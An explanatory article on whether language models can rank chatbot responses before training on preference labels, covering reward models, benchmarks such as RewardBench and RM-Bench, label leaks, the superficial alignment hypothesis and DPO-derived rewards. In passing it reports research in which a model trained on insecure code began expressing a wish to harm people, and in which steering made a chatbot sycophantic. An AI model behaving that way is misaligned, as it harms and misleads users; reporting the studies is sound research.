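# How well language models rank responses before any training on preference labels

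## What it means to rank responses without preference labels

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that build chatbots train such a model further so that its answers suit the people who use it. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs an automatic way to tell better answers from worse ones, because people cannot read every answer that a model produces during training. RLHF therefore uses a reward model, which is a language model that gives each answer a score. It learns to score answers from comparisons in which people picked the best of several answers to the same request.

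Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a very large amount of text, much of it written by people who were explaining, correcting or criticising something. The language model may therefore have some ability to tell a good answer from a bad one before it is trained on any preference labels. How much ability it has at that stage bears on a dispute about whether training on the labels teaches a model what a good answer is or selects a notion it already has.

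### One prompt and two responses

In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), one response correctly presents the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. A second response is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A model ranks the two by giving each a score, and the better response should get the higher score. A publicly available reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a third response that repeated the error at greater length.

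A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token in a large text corpus. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model further trained to follow requests, usually on demonstrations of good answers and often on preference labels too. A *preference label* records which of two responses to a prompt was judged better by a person or by a model standing in for one. A *reward model* is trained on such labels.

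Preference labels come from particular people following particular instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its labels. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

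Much of an early reward model for text came from its base model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI, and added a single layer with random weights that turned the model's final internal representation into one number. They then trained the combined model on human choices. For a task about writing style, 5,000 choices of the best of four continuations were enough to produce a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

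The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The probability depends only on the difference $\Delta$, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. With the scores from the Schrödinger example, the correct response has just over a 50% chance of beating its one-word variant, and the longer wrong response has about a 54% chance of beating the correct one. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Bai and colleagues found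 that the probabilities from reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, while those from models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly underconfident.

### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of response pairs in which a method gives the labelled winner the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scoring the winner 4.48 and the loser 4.47 counts as a full success.

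A method can beat the 50% expected from guessing without assessing quality at all. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. On the harder prompts, a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the voters 59.8% of the time, while the best language-model judge agreed with them 68.6% of the time. The length rule's gain over guessing was therefore about half that of the best judge. On other pairs, where only one answer was verifiably correct, the same rule picked the correct one 46% of the time on average.

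Raters disagree, which also limits how high any method can score, since none can match labels that contradict each other. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling at 60 to 70% for some older human datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and a set of summaries from OpenAI. It cites *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which reports agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, so the limit varies with the data.

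A method can score higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. Suppose that each rater sides with the majority view of a pair 75% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), but a method that always picks the majority view will match a single rater's label 75% of the time. Consistent with this, the detailed results of Lambert and colleagues show one reward model reaching 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and another reaching 76.7% on OpenAI's summaries, both above the supposed limit of 60 to 70%. That range still suggests that a score in the low seventies on such data may already be close to the highest achievable.

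Researchers can measure the ceiling more directly when several people have judged every pair. For *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments on AI-generated graphic design, five raters compared each pair, and the average rater matched the panel's verdict 74.1% of the time. The paper treats any accuracy above 78% on that data as suspect, because leaked answers or faulty labels are more likely causes than skill.

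Some disagreement between annotators is error, which is most likely when two responses are nearly equal in quality. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes much of the rest to differences in what people want. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on the same 10,461 pairs of responses. The two groups differed substantially on individual pairs but ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same order. Ranking individual responses is therefore more sensitive to the choice of annotators than ranking models, and a method's measured accuracy at ranking responses depends partly on whose labels are used as the standard.

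### What the benchmarks contain

Many studies avoid the problem of disagreement by using pairs with a verifiable winner. Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench benchmark has 2,958 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They decided the winner differently in each section. In the easiest chat pairs, a strong model wrote the chosen response and a much weaker one wrote the rejected response. The coding pairs contain a correct program and one with a bug. In the safety section, the right response refuses a dangerous request but answers one that only sounds dangerous. Lambert and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but they had no human preference data for most of the benchmark.

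In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote every correct solution and a language model wrote every incorrect one. Reward models score from 4.3% to 98.7% on these pairs. Guessing would give about 50%, so it cannot explain a score of 4.3%. A model with that score seems to respond consistently to some feature that separates the two groups of solutions, and authorship is an obvious candidate.

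RM-Bench removes this cue from most of its pairs. For chat, coding and mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses, with an error in the rejected one. Human annotators, unit tests or known answers confirmed which response was correct. The cue remains in the pairs about harmful requests, about a fifth of the benchmark, where GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. Each response has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed formatted version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes three measures of accuracy: "Normal" for pairs in the same style, "Easy" for pairs in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and "Hard" for pairs in which it has the plainer one. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model in 2024, averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the Hard comparisons.

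*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the six subject areas, a method must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth, Ties, covers questions with several right answers. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate. A program checked whether responses followed precise instructions. For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote over answers and then inspected every item.

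Scores on RewardBench 2 are not directly comparable to pairwise accuracy. A method that ranked the right response above each of three wrong ones 80% of the time, independently, would pick the right one on only about 51% of prompts. Averages from different papers may not be comparable either. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties prompts because they do not fit its set-up.

### Three ways to rank without training a reward model

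*Likelihood ranking* orders responses by the probability a model assigns to their text, either summed over the tokens or averaged per token. In the Schrödinger example, the two short responses differ in only one word, so their ranking depends on the probability the model assigns to "superposition" or "entanglement" at that point, and to the rest of the sentence after each.

In *prompted judgment*, the researcher shows the model a prompt and responses to it, then asks which response is better or whether a given response is good. The model's judgment is either its written answer or the probability it assigns to that answer.

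A *log-ratio score* is the log-probability of a response under one model or prompt minus its log-probability under another. The subtraction partly cancels the effect of features that make a text probable but are unrelated to its quality, such as common wording. The score can compare the same model with and without a description of a good assistant in its prompt, or a tuned model with the model it was tuned from. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model, gives a reason to treat the second kind of score as a reward.

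### Label leaks

None of these procedures involves training a reward model, but preference information can still enter them. A *label leak* is any way this happens in a method described as label-free.

Preference labels most commonly influence the ranking through the choice of model. Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted as a judge, scored 75.4% on RewardBench without any training as a reward model. But it is instruction-tuned, so its score reflects both pretraining and tuning. Developers often document too little to separate the two. Lambert and colleagues note that the developers of some popular chat models disclosed little more than that they had used DPO. The effects of tuning also persist through later training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from two instruction-tuned versions of the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the results differed depending on the version they started from.

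Labels can also enter through the researcher's choices. A study may try several prompts, or compute a score from each of several internal layers of a model, and report the version that agrees best with the labels. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods on each language-model judge and reported the better one. With two options, the gain from luck is small, but it grows with the number of options. If 30 layers carried no information and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 60% on a set of 100 pairs. Deciding that a high score means "good" can also depend on labels, since anyone who has seen them can turn an accuracy of 30% into 70% by reversing the order.

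The third route is the pretraining text. Web pages include product reviews with star ratings, forum answers with vote counts and, increasingly, conversations with chatbots. Developers may also select pages that resemble such material. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models with published training data, the developers trained a classifier to grade web pages by quality. Its examples of good text came from chatbot dialogues, instruction data and ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to questions. They used the grades to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat.

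Many recent base models have also gone through *midtraining*, a phase between pretraining and the tuning that produces a chatbot. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that this phase often includes text formatted as instructions and answers. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several leading coding models that were midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens, including records of AI agents at work. If the developer does not publish the data, outsiders cannot tell what a "base" model was trained on. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), suspected but unprovable contamination in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, two widely used families of base models, has confounded a good deal of research.

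Ability that precedes preference labels can be tested cleanly only in a base model, because every later stage of training may have used such labels. Pretraining text does include people's judgments, such as statements that an answer is wrong or a review is unfair. These don't invalidate the test, which measures whether a next-token predictor learns what a good response is from such ordinary text. Chatbot transcripts are a problem because the chatbot may have been trained on preference labels, and a base model that learns to imitate the transcripts indirectly acquires part of the labels' effect. Base models from before chatbots came into wide use in late 2022 are less exposed to this problem, but they are also weaker.

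The test can also underestimate a model's ability. A base model continues text and has had no special training in answering questions. If it does badly when asked which of two responses is better, it may be unable to tell them apart, or the wording of the question may not have brought out that ability.

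## Three accounts of what preference labels do

When a reward model ranks responses better than the language model it started from, we can't tell from the improvement alone what the preference labels contributed. Training may have taught the model a new concept of a good answer, linked the score to a concept the model already had, or set how much weight to give familiar qualities such as accuracy, brevity and politeness.

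### The accounts stated exactly

Suppose that a base model can compute $k$ features of a response, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. One might track accuracy, another politeness and another length. In the simplest case a reward model's score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 f_1(x,y) + \dots + w_k f_k(x,y).$$

On the *creation account*, training on labels builds a new feature that the base model lacked. On the *selection account*, the right feature is already among the $k$ features, and training raises its weight while pushing the other weights towards zero. On the *weighting account*, people's judgments depend on several existing features, and training sets their relative weights. Ziegler and colleagues added a layer to GPT-2 that computed a weighted sum of features, but they also trained the layers beneath it, so any of the three processes could have occurred.

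A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost no response is strictly impossible for it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, elicits a capability if it makes accessible behaviours more frequent, and creates one if it makes new behaviours accessible. Similarly, a model can be said to lack a concept if getting the model to use it takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch. Because these judgements depend on the budget, the difference between elicitation and creation is a matter of degree.

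The selection account has the most explicit defenders. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, hold that pretrained models already represent correctness and helpfulness, so post-training only needs to elicit them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They cite studies in which internal features extracted from a base model usually still fitted the model after post-training. They are unsure how complete their account is.

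An older essay, *Alignment By Default*, distinguishes having a concept from using it. A perfect physical simulation of some people would contain their values, but nobody could easily find them in it. The essay gives a 70% chance that systems trained to predict will represent human values in some simple form, and only a 10 to 20% chance that later training on human feedback would then use that representation.

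Support for something like the creation account comes mostly from work on skills such as mathematics, where some researchers have gone on finding gains from ever larger training sets. For the weighting account, the closest formal statement is Li and Liu's description of reward training. If training maximises a reward $R$ while penalising departures from the base model $p_0$, the best resulting model $q$ satisfies

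$$\log\frac{q(y_a \mid x)}{q(y_b \mid x)} = \log\frac{p_0(y_a \mid x)}{p_0(y_b \mid x)} + \frac{R(x,y_a)-R(x,y_b)}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the base model makes $y_a$ a thousand times less likely than $y_b$, the reward gap must exceed about $6.9\beta$ before $y_a$ becomes the likelier response. The formula reweights whole responses, whereas the weighting account concerns qualities, but in both cases the outcome depends on the starting point as well as on the feedback.

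### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of this debate goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which named the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which of its many styles of text to use when answering people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts with good responses, without a reward model or any comparisons between responses. Crowdworkers then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

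The experiment did use some preference information, because readers' votes helped select 400 of the 1,000 examples the model imitated. These were top answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, each with a vote score of at least 10. The votes amount to far less feedback than RLHF normally uses.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured how highly a base model ranked each token in a response written by its tuned chat version, given the same preceding text. Across 1,000 examples, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens outside the top three related to style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The paper also showed that a prompt with instructions and three worked examples could make strong base models match or surpass their tuned versions,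 with no change to the weights.

The token counts probably understate the effect of tuning. The base model predicts each token from everything the chat model has already written, and Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start of a response. A single early "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal, which the base model will then readily continue.

Critics have mainly disputed the idea that a few examples are enough. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained base models on increasing numbers of examples. In mathematics, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Accuracy followed a power law, rising by a roughly constant factor with each doubling of the data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports a similar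 split. Changing only a model's output layer made it safe and non-toxic, but it still did worse than the fully tuned model in mathematics and truthfulness.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 newsletter essay, rejects the hypothesis but keeps the idea of selection, arguing that post-training mostly draws out abilities latent in the base model and that these go well beyond style. Its main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can achieve more than supervised training on millions of worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that a few demonstrations can teach the form of an answer, while reinforcement learning improves the reasoning.

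Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to define "superficial" in terms of bits. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using a pretrained model. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics problems from below 30% to 72.2%. But for SmolLM3, a smaller model, the program that reached its best score was about 6 gigabytes long. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. The results suggest that a little information can be enough for good performance, while the best performance may take far more.

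All these studies measure how well a model writes responses, which is only indirect evidence of how well it ranks them. A model may rank a correct proof above a flawed one even if it could not have written the correct proof. The studies also don't isolate the effect of preference labels, because most used demonstrations, and Lin and colleagues' chat models had gone through several kinds of tuning.

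### What each account predicts

In some experiments, a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this in *the persona selection model* by arguing that a person who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. A commenter on the forum copy replied that most insecure code comes from careless but well-meaning programmers, and that the account would therefore have fitted a harmless model equally well. An account that can explain any result is of little use, so the predictions below are ones that could fail.

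| | Creation | Selection | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no labels | Near 50% once cues such as length are gone | High if the right concept is salient, otherwise unpredictable | High where the qualities agree, unpredictable where they conflict |
| Labels needed | Many, with gradual gains | Few, then a plateau | More as the number of qualities grows |
| Arbitrary preferences | Learnable, at a cost that depends on the rule's complexity | Quick to learn only if the model has a matching concept | Quick to learn only if existing qualities combine to give the rule |
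| Different base models, same labels | Converge as labels accumulate | Converge if both have the concept | Keep differing on trade-offs that the labels don't cover |

The first row depends on *salience*, which is how readily a model settles on a concept when the task does not spell it out. Without labels, a method must rely on whichever concept is most salient, and if that is the wrong one, accuracy can fall below 50%. Under the weighting account, if one response is both more helpful and less harmful, any positive weights on helpfulness and harmlessness will rank it first. If the more helpful response is also more harmful, the ranking depends on the ratio of the weights, and there is no particular reason to expect a base model's ratio to match the raters'.

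Arbitrary preferences offer a sharper test, but only with labels. Wen and colleagues' label-free method did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. All three accounts allow for that failure, since the model had no information about which rule to use, but they differ on what training on labels should do. A model certainly has the concept of the sun, so on the selection account a handful of labels should be enough for it to learn that rule, but not a rule such as preferring the response whose length in characters is divisible by seven. If both rules took the same number of labels to learn, that would count against selection.

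Convergence is a weaker test, because any learner with limited data falls back on what it had before. Even so, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that different base models kept different values after identical preference training, which counts against a strong creation account.

### Counting the labels

Information theory gives a lower limit on how many labels selection requires. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally plausible concepts of a good response and the raters are using one of them. Identifying that concept takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. A label has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit. It carries a full bit when half of the remaining concepts favour each response, because it then rules out half of them. Ten such labels cut 1,000 concepts to about one.

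Real labels contain errors. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the most information it can carry is

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.75$, $H(p)$ is about 0.81, which leaves 0.19 bits per label, so selection takes about 53 labels. An accuracy of 75% fits the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Zhou and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other 82% of the time, counting ties as half. If that means their labels are right about 90% of the time, 19 labels are enough.

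The number of labels needed grows slowly with the size of the list. A million candidates instead of a thousand would only double it, to about 106. Setting ten weights, each to one of eight levels, takes 30 bits, or about 159 labels at 75% accuracy. A new concept that took 10,000 bits to describe would need at least 53,000 labels.

Developers often use far more labels than selection would require. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers of the Llama 2 chat models used about 3 million. That does not refute the selection account, since developers may collect more labels than they need, and the calculation of how many labels selection requires makes several assumptions that favour selection.

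The estimate of 53 labels assumes, for instance, that someone has chosen pairs that divide the candidate concepts evenly. Good qualities tend to occur together, so most pairs can't separate them. If "accurate" and "well written" favour the same response in 95% of pairs, only one pair in twenty helps to distinguish them. With labels that are right 75% of the time, reaching odds of 20 to 1 between even these two concepts takes about 110 randomly chosen pairs on average. Even with ideal pairs, 53 labels would leave some chance of picking the wrong concept.

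The candidates are also unlikely to start out equally plausible. Another commenter on the persona selection post suggested asking how many bits of evidence would raise a model's initial probability for a theory to a given level. A concept that starts at one half needs about one bit, and one that starts at one in a million needs about 20. A more salient concept therefore needs fewer labels, and a model that strongly favours the wrong concept could need many more than 53 labels.

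A more serious omission is that the list may contain a concept that fits the labels better than the intended one. *Alignment By Default* points out that human feedback is only a proxy for what people value. The concept "what these raters will choose" predicts the raters' habits and mistakes as well as their good judgments. The essay suggests that feedback would have to be good enough to pick out human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters choose, and that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. On this view, collecting more labels can eventually select a worse concept.

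Finally, the calculation assumes a learner that rules out concepts perfectly. Actual training adjusts millions or billions of weights in small steps and may change much else in the model. The limit shows that selection could take few labels, but not that existing training methods need so few.

### Ranking, representing and acting on a quality

The accounts are about concepts, but most experiments measure rankings. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model ranks pairs of responses correctly, that it represents the quality people care about, and that it is disposed to act on that quality.

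A model can rank responses correctly without representing their quality. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer needs to represent only length, yet it scores 70% if the better answer is longer in 70 of 100 pairs. Padding every worse answer until it is the longer one would cut this judge's accuracy to zero but would not affect a judge that tracked correctness. Benchmarks that vary style separately from correctness are therefore better evidence of what a model represents than a single accuracy figure.

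A judge can also represent a quality without using it. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one model on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. On a test of school mathematics, the general model got 14.7% of the problems right and the mathematics model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was asked which response was better, it chose the general model's chattier answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. The same study used GPT-4o to label arithmetic and reasoning errors, so it could probably have found many of the mistakes, but the general request for a better response did not lead it to put correctness first.

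A model may recognize a quality without being disposed to act on it, because judging a response and writing one are different tasks. A base model that continues a careless forum thread will tend to write another careless reply, even if it could rank a careful reply higher when asked. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers strengthened a chatbot's internal features that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in human writing. The chatbot then became sycophantic or sarcastic. Such experiments show that a representation can change behaviour, which scores on response pairs cannot establish.

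## What theory says a language model's probabilities encode

A language model assigns a probability to every response. If theory could turn those probabilities into a measure of quality, ranking responses would not require preference labels. Two theories attempt something close to this. The first comes from direct preference optimization (DPO) and derives a reward from the difference between two models. The second uses one model and treats next-token training as inferring what the writers of the training text were trying to achieve. Both derivations are mathematically valid, but whether the reward tracks quality depends on where the models and the text came from.

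### From a reward to a tuned model and back

Developers who use RLHF want the tuned model $\pi$ to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model they started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual way of writing this goal for a prompt $x$:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

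The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for departing from the reference model.

To find the best $\pi$, multiply each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

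In terms of $\pi^*$, the whole objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence cannot be negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

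Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ideal tuned model gives them probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. Half the log-ratio is −0.41 for the first response and 0.59 for the second. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the rewards. Adding $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 0.41, to each value recovers the rewards of 0 and 1.

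With real text, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. DPO therefore skips the separate reward model and adjusts $\pi$ until the differences in $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, a log-ratio of this form can express any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

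### Any two models define a reward

The inversion works even if $\pi^*$ was never trained on preference labels. Christian and colleagues point out that, given any two models, the formula produces a reward for which the second is the ideal tuned version of the first. The main condition is that each model gives some probability to anything the other can write, and language models with the same vocabulary almost always meet it. Even random damage to a model's weights would define a reward under which the damaged model is better than the original.

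Christian and colleagues used this to compare two model families. They computed the reward that would turn the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B into that of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" scored lowest. The result describes a difference in values between the models and gives no reason to think either answer is better.

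Raw log-ratios are unreliable for very improbable tokens. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other gives it $10^{-9}$, the log-ratio is 6.9, while a sensible word that rises from 10% to 50% gets only 1.6. To get a readable result, Christian and colleagues multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the nonsense token's score to almost zero.

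A log-ratio can also compare two stages of training on demonstrations. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained on example answers with a copy saved halfway through that training. They illustrated the score with two answers to a question about overtime pay, one correct and one altered to multiply an hourly rate by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The log-ratio was low at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens. The second half of training had apparently improved the model's grasp of the relevant arithmetic, so in this example the change between the two copies helped distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one.

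Whether a log-ratio tracks quality therefore depends on how the two models were trained. Even suitable training may not be enough, since *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that log-ratio rewards tend to generalise worse than rewards from dedicated reward models.

### A reward from one model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive an *endogenous reward* from a single model in *Generalist Reward Models*. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain examples of behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning learns behaviour from a reward. Their version is offline, meaning the learner has only a fixed set of examples, here existing text.

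The derivation treats writing as a series of choices. At step $h$ the state $s_h$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_h$ is the next token. A *soft Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ gives the total reward that a writer can expect after choosing token $a$ in state $s$, including a bonus for keeping later choices varied. The writer is assumed to choose better tokens more often, without always choosing the best:

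$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}, \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the soft value of the state, and $\alpha$ controls how random the choices are. Language models already turn scores into probabilities this way, so their raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, can serve as $Q$.

Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for the reward that makes the observed texts score as high as possible compared with what a writer could have achieved from the same starting point. For each text, it maximises

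$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - V(s_1).$$

Without the subtraction, a reward could do well simply by giving every text a high score. Now $Q(s_h,a_h)$ is the immediate reward for a token plus the value of the state it leads to, so $r(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1})$. After this substitution, and with the value set to zero once the text has ended, the terms can be regrouped as

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big[Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_h)\big] = \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h).$$

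The right-hand side is $\alpha$ times the log-likelihood of the text, which next-token training maximises. A model that predicts the text optimally therefore also solves this inverse reinforcement learning problem.

Parts of this result appeared in earlier work. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast one inverse reinforcement learning method as an extension of ordinary likelihood training. *Beyond Imitation* proved a similar equivalence for training on demonstrations. Li and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining and argued that it yields a general-purpose reward model without extra training.

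The reward for a single token is

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1}).$$

When the rewards for a whole response are added up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first remains:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

The theory adds an interpretation of likelihood, but since $V(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, the endogenous reward ranks those responses exactly as summed likelihood does.

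The experiments in *Generalist Reward Models* used a different score, however. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that early tokens influence everything after them. On RM-Bench, each token's weight was 93% of the previous token's, until it reached a minimum of 3% of the first token's weight at the 50th token. In a response of 300 tokens, the first 49 would have about 65% of the total weight.

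With unequal weights the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score can order responses differently from likelihood. The score also depends on the absolute level of the logits, which next-token training leaves undetermined. As *From r to Q* notes, adding the same number to all the logits in a given state doesn't change the model's probabilities. This shift moves reward from one token to its neighbour, which doesn't affect the ranking when every token counts equally but can change a weighted total. Li and colleagues' benchmark results therefore don't directly test the equivalence they proved.

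### Two responses and three scores

Suppose response A has 20 tokens, response B has 60, and two models give them the log-probabilities below. The log-ratio for each response is the first model's log-probability minus the second's.

| | Response A | Response B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, first model | −30 | −60 | A |
| Average per token, first model | −1.5 | −1.0 | B |
| Log-probability, second model | −32 | −66 | A |
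| Log-ratio | 2 | 6 | B |
| Log-ratio per token | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tie |

Summed likelihood ranks A first because A is shorter. Each token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so extra tokens can't raise it. B's tokens are easier to predict on average, so B ranks first when the summed log-likelihood is divided by length. B also ranks first on the log-ratio, but only because it is longer. The log-ratio per token is the same positive number for both responses, and B has three times as many tokens.

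The derivations above support summed scores but don't justify averaging, which is a practical correction for length. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that it is unclear how to generate text from length-averaged probabilities, so a per-token ranking may not correspond to anything a model would do.

The likelihood and log-ratio rankings can disagree even when a model has learned its raters' preferences perfectly. As Li and Liu's formula showed, the odds after ideal tuning still depend on the starting model's odds. Chen and colleagues give a version in terms of votes, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer B:

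$$\frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi^*(A \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

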